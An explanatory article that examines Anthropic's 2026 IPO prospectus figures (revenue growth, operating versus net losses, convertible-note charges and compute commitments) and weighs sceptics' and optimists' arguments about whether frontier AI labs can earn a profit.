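# Whether frontier AI labs can turn a profit after Anthropic's 2026 prospectus leak

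## What the leaked prospectus showed and how to read it

Anthropic is an American company, founded in 2021, that develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them. Like OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it is one of a handful of frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Building and running these models takes enormous amounts of compute (chips, servers, data centres and the power for them, whether rented or owned). For most of their history, the independent labs have spent much more than they earned, and investors have covered the difference. People have argued for years about whether these labs can become profitable, mostly without seeing their accounts.

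The first real accounts for Anthropic came out by accident on 28 September 2026, in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. A prospectus (Form S-1 in the United States) is the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the securities regulator, before it sells shares to the public. It contains the company's accounts, its main contracts and a long list of risks.

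Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. Its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, grew from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion. Its net loss, which takes into account every gain and charge, including accounting charges that use no cash, was $42 billion. All these figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the company, and a reader who relies on one without knowing how it was calculated will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

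### From the confidential draft to the share sale

Anthropic sent the draft to the regulator almost four months before the leak. It announced the submission on 1 June in a short statement with no financial figures (Anthropic, 2026). American rules let a company submit a draft privately so that it can address the regulator's comments before investors and competitors see the numbers.

The last full year in the leaked draft was therefore 2025, which had ended nine months before outsiders read about it. That delay matters more for Anthropic than for most businesses, because its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was about two and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. The draft's 2025 figures were accurate, but they described a much smaller company than Anthropic was by mid-2026.

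Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the figures matched the leaked ones. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion and the net loss at $41.965 billion. Revenue had been $386 million the year before and $41 million in 2023, when Anthropic began selling its models. The filing left the price range and the number of shares blank, as Rijo noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). It also had a blank after the dollar sign for the total of the company's compute commitments, which are its contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years.

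A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The changes were mainly financial. The amendment replaced the half-year accounts with unaudited accounts for the nine months to 30 September and added the missing total for commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers the changes in detail. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic set the final price on 18 November, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq that month.

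### How a frontier lab earns and spends money

Most of Anthropic's income comes from businesses that connect their own software to Claude and pay according to how much text the model reads and writes for them. The rest comes from subscriptions, which charge a fixed fee for the chatbot and coding tools. In 2025, usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), a Chinese summary of foreign press reports on the draft. That makes usage roughly 83% of the total. In the first half of 2026 it was 80%, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026).

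Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Businesses that already have an account with either company can buy Claude there and have it billed on the same invoice. The split above already includes these sales. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which relays Reuters' reading of the draft, they came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of revenue, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share at 48% for the first half of 2026.

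Amazon and Google keep a cut of the Claude sales made through them. Reuters calculated that it came to about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents of each dollar. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Amazon keeps around $16 and Anthropic gets around $84. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as an expense under sales, marketing and partnerships. This makes its revenue higher than if it recorded only the $84, which slightly affects the ratios below, but its loss is the same either way.

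Compute is the largest expense, and it covers both training and inference. Training is the computing work that produces a model, including the research runs that lead up to it. Inference is running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Inference costs rise and fall roughly with use, so a lab that charges more for a request than the request costs to answer does better the more it sells. A lab spends money on training before the new model has earned anything, and the amount depends on how ambitious the lab is about that model, not on how many customers the current one has. A lab can make money on every request and still report an operating loss, because it is spending the proceeds and more on the next model. Much of the dispute over frontier labs is about whether to treat training as an investment that will eventually taper off or as a permanent cost of staying in business.

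The leaked draft had a single line for compute and infrastructure, $7.33 billion in 2025. That was three times the 2024 figure and 58% of the year's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to the figures in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The rest went on staff, sales and smaller items. Franzen's figures for the first half of 2026 show a rough breakdown. Of about $17 billion in operating expenses, compute and infrastructure took $8.95 billion, a little over half. Personnel took $3.15 billion and sales, marketing and partnerships took $3.17 billion, a little under a fifth each.

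### A larger loss on much larger sales

The figures for the two years, side by side:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $386 million | $4.585 billion |
| Operating expenses | about $3.4 billion | $12.65 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure (part of the line above) | about $2.4 billion | $7.33 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.98 billion | $8.06 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | about $7.70 | $1.76 |

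(The 2024 expenses are the sum of that year's revenue and operating loss, and the 2024 compute figure is a third of the 2025 one.)

The last row divides each year's loss by that year's sales. In 2024 Anthropic lost $2.98 billion on $0.386 billion of sales, or about $7.70 per dollar of sales. In 2025 it lost $8.06 billion on $4.585 billion, or $1.76 per dollar. The loss became 2.7 times as large in dollars but fell by more than three quarters relative to sales. Both descriptions circulated after the leak, and both are accurate.

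Anthropic's operating loss grew in dollars from 2024 to 2025 but shrank relative to sales. Revenue rose by $4.2 billion and operating expenses by $9.3 billion, so each additional dollar of sales came with about $2.20 of additional cost. That was far below the roughly $8.70 Anthropic spent per dollar of sales in 2024, so average spending per dollar of sales fell. But the loss in dollars keeps growing as long as each additional dollar of sales comes with more than a dollar of additional cost. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the additional cost was about 90 cents per additional dollar of sales, and the operating loss shrank to $693 million.

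The fall from $7.70 to $1.76 is good evidence that customers wanted the product, but weaker evidence about whether Anthropic earns anything on each sale. Anthropic's sales in 2024 were so small next to its research spending that almost any commercial success would have improved the ratio dramatically. A company can also lower this ratio a long way by selling a great deal at a thin margin, or even below cost. The 2025 figure would have been slightly higher, at $1.90, if Anthropic had left the $351 million in cloud sales fees out of its revenue.

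*Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) incorrectly attributes more than 91% of the operating loss to computing infrastructure. Dividing the $7.33 billion compute cost by the $8 billion loss gives about that number, but the operating loss is total costs minus revenue, so compute's share of it depends on which costs the revenue is assumed to have covered. Compute was 58% of Anthropic's spending, and there is no particular reason to assume that revenue covered the other costs first.

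Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, about two and a half times that year's operating loss. The comparison is rough because an operating loss includes some costs that use no cash, such as pay in shares. Still, the company was in no immediate danger of running out of money, and it raised much more in the following months.

The draft also disclosed $518 billion of obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has agreed to spend this money in later years and will record it as an expense as suppliers deliver the capacity. None of it is in the 2025 operating loss, though readers tended to add it to the losses. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gives the period as the next decade. The individual contracts are consistent with that; the one with Amazon, for instance,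 runs until April 2036. A summary box above Reuters' report in The Korea Times places the whole $518 billion in the coming year, which is wrong by a factor of about ten.

Even spread over ten years, the sum averages $52 billion a year, seven times what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025. About 80% of it is under contracts that either require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity or don't allow it to cancel. By the November amendment, all purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895 billion.

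### Why the net loss was five times the operating loss

The $42 billion net loss that made headlines in September is the figure least related to selling AI. The net loss was $41.965 billion and the operating loss was $8.06 billion, a difference of $33.9 billion. Reuters reported an accounting charge of roughly $34 billion, which explains almost all of that difference.

The charge comes from convertible notes, which Anthropic used to raise some of its money. A convertible note is a debt that the company will usually settle with shares rather than cash. Until then, Anthropic records the note as a debt and re-estimates its value each time it draws up accounts. If the company has become more valuable, the shares that the noteholder can claim are worth more, so the recorded debt rises. Accounting rules treat that rise as a loss. It counts toward the net loss for the period but not the operating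 loss, because it doesn't come from running the business.

In a hypothetical case, a lab raises $1 billion by selling a note that the holder can exchange for 100 million shares. The shares are worth $10 each that day, so the lab records a debt of $1 billion. Over the year it takes in $2 billion from customers and spends $3 billion, for an operating loss of $1 billion. Shortly before the year ends, new investors buy shares at $50, so the note could now be exchanged for shares worth $5 billion. The lab raises the recorded debt to $5 billion and reports the $4 billion increase as a charge. Its net loss is $5 billion, five times its operating loss, although the charge uses no cash.

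If sales and costs stay the same for another year while the shares fall from $50 to $30, the recorded debt drops to $3 billion. The lab reports a $2 billion gain on the note, which turns its $1 billion operating loss into a $1 billion net profit, even though its investors have lost 40% of their money. For a company with many such notes, net profit can move in the opposite direction from the company's fortunes, so it is nearly useless for judging whether the company can earn more than it spends.

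The notes do dilute the earlier owners. Suppose the lab in the example had 400 million shares before the holder converted and 500 million afterwards. The earlier owners' stake falls from 100% to 80%. They gave up a fifth of the company for $1 billion, which looks like a poor bargain once that fifth is worth several times as much. But the lab never has to cover that loss with money from customers, and once the note has become shares, the debt disappears from the accounts and the charges stop.

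(Almazora calls the items behind the gap "writedowns", which is nearly the reverse of what happened. A company writes down an asset when the asset has lost value. Anthropic wrote up a debt because its own shares had gained value.)

Amazon is among the holders. It bought $8.0 billion of convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and these are now converting into nonvoting preferred shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report.

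The same mechanism produced far larger losses in 2026 because Anthropic's value rose so steeply. The company was worth $183 billion at the time of Fortune's December 2025 cover story and $965 billion by June (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, compared with the operating loss of $693 million. About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from revaluing convertible notes, derivatives and "simple agreements for future equity", in which investors pay now for shares they receive later. Franzen found another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments in the cash-flow statement. Together with the operating loss, these charges add up to about a billion dollars more than the net loss, so Anthropic must also have had some non-operating income, most likely interest on its cash.

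In the third quarter, Anthropic's net loss again far exceeded its operating loss, though the gap was smaller. The net loss was $23.3 billion and the operating loss was $567 million. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) attributes most of the difference to the notes. Over nine months, the net loss was about $104 billion and the operating loss was $1.3 billion.

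Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the public filing, dismisses the first-half loss as "the stock going up" and describes the notes as "already de facto converted". This seems right economically, since nobody expected the holders to ask for their cash back when the shares were worth so much more. But the accounts follow the notes' legal status, and the third-quarter charge shows that some were still on the books as debt after June. Once all the notes have converted into shares, there will be nothing left to revalue, and Anthropic's net result should be much closer to its operating result.

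## The case that the losses will persist

The convertible notes will eventually stop distorting Anthropic's results, but some commentators expect frontier labs to keep spending more than they take in from customers. They argue that every answer from a model uses compute, so a lab can't add customers at almost no extra cost, as an ordinary software company can. A lab must also keep training new models or lose customers to better ones. Some rivals earn their money elsewhere and can sell AI without a profit, which holds prices down. These commentators conclude that costs will rise about as fast as revenue and growth will never close the gap.

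Few of these writers argue for every step, and they don't all reach the same conclusion.

### Every answer costs compute

A software company spends heavily on writing a program and almost nothing on each additional copy. If a program costs $100 million to write and sells for $100 a copy, the company breaks even at about a million copies and keeps nearly all of the revenue after that. A lab, by contrast, pays for compute with every request. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, an August 2026 post, the economist Brad DeLong describes the business as "train and infer, train and infer", with operating costs that stay high even as prices fall.

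Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, has argued for years that the losses will persist. In October 2025, he published figures from people with knowledge of Anthropic's cloud bills in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. According to a werd.io commentary of the same title, the figures put Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud alone at well over 100% of its revenue. By May 2026, Zitron (2026) was arguing in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that Anthropic's costs rise linearly with revenue and will do so "in perpetuity".

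Linear growth in costs, though, produces a lasting loss only if each additional dollar of sales adds at least a dollar of cost. Anthropic's costs rose by at least as much as its sales between 2024 and 2025, but by less than its sales between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

Two days after the leak, the technology blogger John Gruber (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that revenue was growing so fast "because they're selling compute at a loss", citing the $13 billion Anthropic spent to make $5 billion in 2025. But the $13 billion includes training, staff and marketing, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic lost money on the answers it sold. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was about twice the total cost of compute and infrastructure, including training, according to Lorica (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO*. The sceptics are right that answers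 cost money, but that alone doesn't show that the losses will last.

### Models go out of date within months

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, attributes the losses to training. In August the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Anthropic was making money on every token, the small unit of text by which labs charge. Marcus accepted that this might be true of running a finished model. In a passage that DeLong quotes, he wrote that this would settle the matter if models lasted as long as train tracks, but they "become old news in a matter of months".

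A railway that spends $10 billion on track and uses it for 40 years has to recover $250 million a year, while a lab that spends $10 billion on a model that sells well for six months has to recover all of it in that time, then spend the same amount on the next model. Marcus's "guess" was that Anthropic made no profit per token after this cost.

The prospectus supports the premise that models have short commercial lives. Models released within the preceding six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calls this a "rapid race against churn". Lorica thinks that Anthropic could raise its margins for a while by cutting research, but would risk giving competitors an opening. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, so the company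 seems to agree about the risk.

Customers can also leave easily. According to a passage of the November amendment quoted in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic's revenue is "primarily consumption-based", and much of it comes without a long-term contract. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

Still, the 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how quickly customers adopt new models, not how many Anthropic would lose by slowing down. A customer who moves from one Claude model to the next hasn't left Anthropic, and might have stayed even if the new model had arrived a year later.

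DeLong has a different objection to Marcus, which is that training costs cut deeply into profits only if models keep getting much better. If they do, each new model is worth more to its users, and a small group of labs could probably charge some of them more for it. Or the better model attracts new kinds of customer, and the lab recovers the cost through higher sales. With enough sales, even a model that lasts six months can earn back the cost of training it. Marcus offered no estimate of how much a model earns in its lifetime, so the argument from models' short lives is incomplete. DeLong's reply is also incomplete, because it assumes that labs can charge more for a better model, which depends on what their rivals charge.

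### Netscape and the large platforms

DeLong doubts that they can, and this is where the sceptical case is at its most interesting. On DeLong's account Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft are "burning cash" on AI to deny everyone else a margin. They already own very profitable platforms and want to stop a new one from growing up beside them, so they don't need AI to pay for itself. Anthropic and its prospective investors, DeLong writes, "should study Netscape and its fate". (The comparison is DeLong's own. The post bears Marcus's name in its heading and goes on to summarise an article by Marcus, so it is easy to credit the wrong person.)

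Netscape made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s and charged businesses for it. Microsoft feared that browsers would make Windows matter less, so it gave its own browser, Internet Explorer, away and included it with Windows. Microsoft could win without making money from browsers because it earned its money from Windows and office software. Netscape had to stop charging for its browser in 1998, and agreed later that year to sell itself to the internet provider AOL.

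Kedrosky alludes to the same episode without naming Netscape. He recalls Microsoft's threat to cut off the "air supply" of a company run by Marc Andreessen, Netscape's co-founder. Kedrosky worries more about supply than price. Anthropic has promised most of its future compute spending to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell competing services and take a cut of the Claude sales they handle. Ike Brannon of the Jack Kemp Foundation made a similar argument in *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers*, published by RealClearMarkets in May. When a few powerful suppliers control a company's largest cost and have the motive and capital to copy its product, competition tends to eat up the profit.

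The parallel with Netscape is imperfect in two ways that favour Anthropic. First, an extra copy of Internet Explorer cost Microsoft almost nothing, whereas Google has to pay for the compute behind every extra Gemini answer. The sceptics' point about the cost of answers therefore applies to the platforms too, and a price war in AI gets more expensive for the aggressor as it wins customers. Second, Amazon and Google gain when Claude sells well because they take a cut of the sales, and Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft had no comparable reason to keep Netscape alive. However, Anthropic rents computers from the platforms it competes with, which Netscape didn't have to do.

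DeLong's larger argument, the "Airline Scenario", would apply even if the platforms attacked no one. In this scenario, a technology is immensely useful but its providers earn almost nothing, because customers can always get something nearly as good from someone else. Rivals can copy a leading model cheaply by training a smaller one on its answers (distillation). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down further. In *Welcome to Anthropic’s IPO*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) expects cheaper AI to be good enough for the vast majority of businesses and individuals.

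This partly conflicts with the argument from short model lives. If last year's quality is good enough for most customers, they have little reason to leave a lab that trains new models less often. A sceptic could answer that the market splits in two. Undemanding customers go to the cheapest supplier, while those willing to pay a premium want the newest model, so a lab that stops training loses the premium customers and can't make money on the rest. That seems coherent, but it doesn't show how many customers would pay a premium.

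DeLong believes that models are becoming a commodity but concedes that this "is an assumption, not something demonstrated". DeLong also admits to having held the same view of Google and Facebook when they were young, and to having been very wrong.

### How the premises combine

The argument depends on both short model lives and low prices. A hypothetical lab spends $10 billion to train a model. Over the next six months, it sells $20 billion of answers, which cost $10 billion of compute to produce, so it breaks even.

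Suppose a rival cuts its prices by 30% and the lab has to match the cut. The same answers now bring in $14 billion and still cost $10 billion to produce. That leaves $4 billion towards a $10 billion training bill, so the lab loses $6 billion. To break even within six months at the new price, the lab would have to sell two and a half times as many answers. If the next model costs $20 billion to train, the lab would have to sell five times the original number.

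The lab would also recover its money if the model kept selling at the same rate for 15 months instead of six, or if the rival hadn't cut its prices. A 30% fall in the cost of inference would halve the loss, from $6 billion to $3 billion. Whether a real lab loses money therefore depends on the combined effect of these quantities, and none of the sceptics has published a calculation showing that the result must be a loss.

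### How much the sceptics claim

Zitron makes the strongest claim, which covers the whole industry. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, he calls "there is no path to profitability" a reasonable and logical statement about AI companies. In *Running Dry* (2026), he expects the boom to end when lenders and investors stop covering the shortfall. In DeLong's summary, Marcus claims only that if Anthropic can't make a lasting profit after paying for constant retraining, nobody else can. DeLong himself claims that nobody will make "super-fortunes" by selling model services, which is milder than the Netscape comparison suggests because a lab could still earn a modest profit.

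Others say only that profits are not coming soon. Kedrosky, quoted in *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026), thinks the prospectus shows the business at its best, just before it becomes much more capital-intensive. *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post that quotes this sentence from Anthropic's amended prospectus: "We expect our costs will increase over time and our losses will continue". Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence is poor evidence of what Anthropic's managers privately expect.

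Other critics object to the price of the shares. One research firm valued Anthropic at $150 billion when the market was expecting up to $2 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Research Firm Calls Anthropic's Upcoming IPO 'Unprecedented Test of Investor Gullibity'* (2026). A company that could never earn anything would not be worth $150 billion, so this objection is compatible with a fairly hopeful view of Anthropic's profits. In *The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*, Chakravorti (2026) expects open-weight models to cap the labs' margins and lasting value to move to infrastructure, but adds that the share sales need not be "a bust".

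Some versions of the case use the wrong loss. Gruber quotes a joke by Marcus that Anthropic's proposed valuation was "-50 times 2025 losses", but that multiple is correct only for the $42 billion net loss. The ratio means little, because it rises to about 250 when calculated on the smaller operating loss. Rubio-Licht attributes the third-quarter net loss largely to computing costs, but most of it came from the convertible notes.

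Skeptics also argue that any reported profit would disappear under honest accounting. DeLong distrusts profits reported as "adjusted operating income". Zitron attributed the expected second-quarter profit to SpaceX's temporary discount on computing capacity, and in November Marcus still described the quarter as "one anomalous, heavily subsidized quarter".

### Gruber's prediction and the October filing

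Gruber predicted on 30 September that Anthropic would feed the press stories about being profitable under accounting methods it wouldn't define, but would not "make such claims in writing". The filing could test this prediction.

Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's public prospectus, for which the company is legally liable, showed an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, or 8% of revenue. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that this was the company's first operating profit. The figure is unadjusted, and Lorica notes that the cost of training new models has already been deducted. The press story that provoked Zitron in May had forecast $559 million.

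Gruber was wrong about what Anthropic would put in writing. Marcus's August guess doesn't fit the second quarter as a whole, because revenue covered that quarter's training as well as its inference. The quarter's profit also rules out the strictest version of Zitron's claim, that costs always rise as fast as revenue.

Anthropic's second-quarter profit doesn't show that it can stay profitable. According to DeLong, Marcus called that quarter an anomaly in August, partly because it came before the price wars and at the peak of a fad for using as many tokens as possible. The third quarter went roughly as Marcus expected. Revenue growth fell from more than 140% to 47%, according to the CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), and Anthropic went back to an operating loss. This supports Marcus's view, though one poor quarter can't establish that the good one was a fluke.

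The sceptics' other premises still hold. Answering queries still takes compute, and Anthropic still has to replace its models every few months, though it has now shown that it can pay for both in a good quarter. The premise about rivals now matters most, because Anthropic earned its profit at spring 2026 prices. If competitors force those prices down faster than the cost of running models falls, the second quarter is a poor guide to later ones.

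After the filing, Zitron made a different argument from the one in May. *Exit Liquidity* calls the excitement over profitability "irrelevant" because Anthropic has since taken on obligations so large that it is "a completely different company". Williams, who is much more favourable to Anthropic, also thinks it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. A lab that has already signed for capacity has to pay for it even if sales disappoint, whereas costs that rise and fall with revenue would shrink.

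## The case that frontier labs can earn a profit

The optimists accept the sceptics' list of costs but disagree about their size relative to sales. They argue that customers already pay several times what an answer costs to produce, and that sales are growing fast enough for the surplus to cover training and all other costs. They see the $8.06 billion operating loss of 2025 as the cost of building a business that took in $11.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

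That would be a good investment. Anthropic's operating losses for 2024 and 2025 were about $11 billion, and three years of quarterly profits like the second quarter's $974 million would repay them. But Anthropic lost money again in the third quarter, so optimists need a reason to think the second quarter better reflects what the business can earn.

### What customers pay for an answer and what it costs

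Those who expect a profit point mainly to the gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute used to answer requests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells estimates of the AI industry's costs and revenues, estimated in May that Anthropic's margin had risen from 38% to more than 70% since the start of the year (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026, *AI Value Capture*).

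The case for profit rests partly on cheaper production. In SemiAnalysis's tests on open models, Nvidia's newer chips produced about 17 times as many tokens per second as the H100 generation and cost about 70% more to own and run, so each token cost roughly a tenth as much. Anthropic had cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, but a token that costs a tenth as much to produce and sells for a third as much leaves a bigger margin. Customers also moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, which raised the average price they paid.

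These estimates come from an outside firm, SemiAnalysis, which is an enthusiastic customer and has spent on Claude at a rate of almost $11 million a year, but they can be checked against the prospectus. Compute fell from more than 250% of quarterly revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, as the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) points out in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*. Even if all of that 48% had gone on inference, Anthropic would have kept 52 cents of each dollar of revenue, before the cut that Amazon and Google take. Much of it went on training, so the true margin on inference must have been higher. At spring 2026 prices, customers were paying far more than their answers cost to produce.

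### Spreading the cost of training

In the August podcast *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, 2026), host Dwarkesh Patel sees a huge economy of scale in training, because a lab can spread the cost of teaching a model a skill over billions of users. If a model costs $10 billion to train, training takes 50 cents of each dollar of revenue when the model brings in $20 billion, but 10 cents when it brings in $100 billion. The argument depends on sales growing faster than training budgets.

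*Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) describes one source of continuing revenue. Anthropic's best customers are programmers, and some of the software they write with Claude calls an AI model every time someone uses it. A programmer who builds a trip planner or a tool for sorting email pays Anthropic once to build it, and the finished product may then bring in revenue for Anthropic for years. The prospectus is consistent with customers buying more over time. Net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900% in September, according to Rijo. But the trip planner's developer can switch to another model, and a simple product of that sort might work just as well on a cheaper one.

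Hobart argues that Anthropic made an operating profit because its revenue grew faster than its spending, and jokes that the profit was a mistake the company has since corrected by growing faster. A lab that earns a high margin on each request and doesn't have enough compute should indeed buy more, even if that means a temporary loss. But the third quarter doesn't fit this explanation very well, because Anthropic made a loss while adding less quarterly revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Damodaran blames the slowdown on a shortage of compute, but also on two problems that more compute wouldn't solve: OpenAI's gains in market share and businesses switching to cheaper open models.

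### Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing

On 28 October, two days after Anthropic published its prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that "Anthropic is profitable." The company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It had raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still had $131 billion.

Anthropic had used, on balance, only about $10 billion of its investors' money to reach quarterly sales above that amount, which isn't apparent from its net losses. Still, most of the $131 billion had arrived within the year, so Anthropic had had little time to spend it. Mowshowitz also put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash, and said it would need more. Calling Anthropic "profitable" also needs qualifying, because it made an operating profit in the second quarter but not over the first half as a whole.

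Mowshowitz wrote five days before the amendment revealed the third-quarter operating loss. Some of the quarter's results were already public, including revenue of about $16.8 billion and, according to press reports, an adjusted operating margin of 11%. (An adjusted margin leaves out costs the company chooses to exclude, such as stock-based pay.) Mowshowitz called the growth "not good", attributed it mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The amendment put the adjusted margin at 15%.

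Mowshowitz's next weekly post, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), opens with a different passage of the amendment, in which Anthropic warns that AI may soon speed up its own research dramatically. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), from 19 November, makes a one-line joke about the share sale and recommends the new Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest tasks. Neither introduction returns to the verdict on profit. If weak models caused the slow quarter, a strong new model is a reason to expect a better quarter, but the fourth-quarter accounts will show whether results improved.

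### A forecast of a billion-dollar profit

SemiAnalysis had made a prediction on 8 July that is easier to test. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast that Anthropic would earn a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also predicted that Anthropic would use its lead in sales to businesses, and its high margins, to pay for new models that would extend that lead.

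Neither the headline nor the introduction defines "profit". DeLong, who reposted the introduction with a commentary, reconstructed the figure as an operating profit of $1.1–1.2 billion, based on a 10% margin on quarterly revenue of $11–12 billion. That is the most natural reading, and on that measure the forecast was wrong by more than $1.5 billion, though other measures give different results.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Above $1 billion? |
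|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | loss of $567 million | no |
| Operating profit without the donation-matching charge | about $1.4 billion | yes |
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.5 billion | yes |
| Net profit | loss of $23.3 billion | no |

(The second row adds back a $2.0 billion charge that used no cash, for a programme in which Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity. The third takes the 15% adjusted margin that Nolan reports and applies it to revenue of $16.96 billion.)

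The forecast failed because of costs. Revenue was more than 40% above the range in DeLong's reconstruction, and a 10% margin on it would have produced $1.7 billion. The donation charge has little to do with the economics of AI, and it would be harsh to blame an outside forecaster for missing it. The $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent renting short-term compute, at short notice and a higher price, is more damaging to the forecast's reasoning. DeLong had identified costs growing much more slowly than revenue as one of the forecast's three supports, and had asked in July whether suppliers would raise their prices and take back some of the labs' margin.

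### Outbidding everyone else for compute

Expensive compute hurt Anthropic in the third quarter, but Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks scarce compute favours the leading labs. The industry measures compute by the electricity it draws. Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of capacity costs about $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from it. A company that can earn only $20 million from the same megawatt can't afford to pay more than that. Anthropic could pay $25 million, double its money and spend the surplus on training a better model, which would earn more per megawatt and let it bid higher still.

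Compute therefore goes to whoever earns most from it. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking about 30% of the capacity added worldwide in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever buys most of the new capacity soon has most of the total. On this trend, the two labs would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. Patel finds this "scary as hell" and can think of little that would prevent it except slower progress or heavy regulation.

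A lab that can outbid others for one more megawatt may still not make a profit overall. Dylan Patel estimates that about 40% of a lab's compute serves customers and the rest goes to research and training. A hypothetical lab with 100 megawatts at $13 million each pays $1.3 billion a year. If the 40 megawatts that serve customers earn $50 million each, it takes in $2 billion, which leaves $700 million for staff, sales and other costs. That is about $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, compared with about $2 in Anthropic's second quarter. If the price of all its capacity rises to $20 million a megawatt, the compute bill equals its revenue. The lab could still pay $40 million for one extra megawatt to serve customers and profit from it, but paying that price for all its capacity would bankrupt it.

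Some prices have already passed that point. SpaceX built capacity without lining up a customer first, then sold it to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million a megawatt. Dylan Patel expects most compute to stay below $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027, because builders usually need a signed customer before they can borrow. But he also thinks the labs would have to pay $25–50 million to take 70% of new capacity in 2028. At those prices, the lab in the example would need to earn between $62.5 million and $125 million from each megawatt that serves customers, just to pay for compute. He thinks $100 million or more is possible if the labs can keep releasing their best models. Anthropic's third quarter looks like an early and much smaller case of the same difficulty, since the price of its extra compute helped push it into a loss.

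### How far ahead a lab has to stay

A lab can outbid others only while its models earn much more than theirs. Dylan Patel says that anyone can now rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download the Chinese open-weight model Kimi and earn more than the compute costs. This supports the claim that AI can be profitable, but a frontier lab has to charge more than someone running Kimi, because it also pays for research that they get free.

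Nishball and colleagues argue that competition won't push that price down, partly because open models are noticeably worse for real office work. They also argue that compute is so scarce that no single lab can serve the whole market, so nobody gains much by undercutting. But scarcity also raises the labs' costs. If the world builds enough data centres, compute gets cheaper, but a rival with spare capacity then has a strong incentive to start a price war. The optimistic case requires either compute that is scarce enough to protect prices but cheap enough to leave a margin, or a lead in quality large enough that customers will pay extra regardless.

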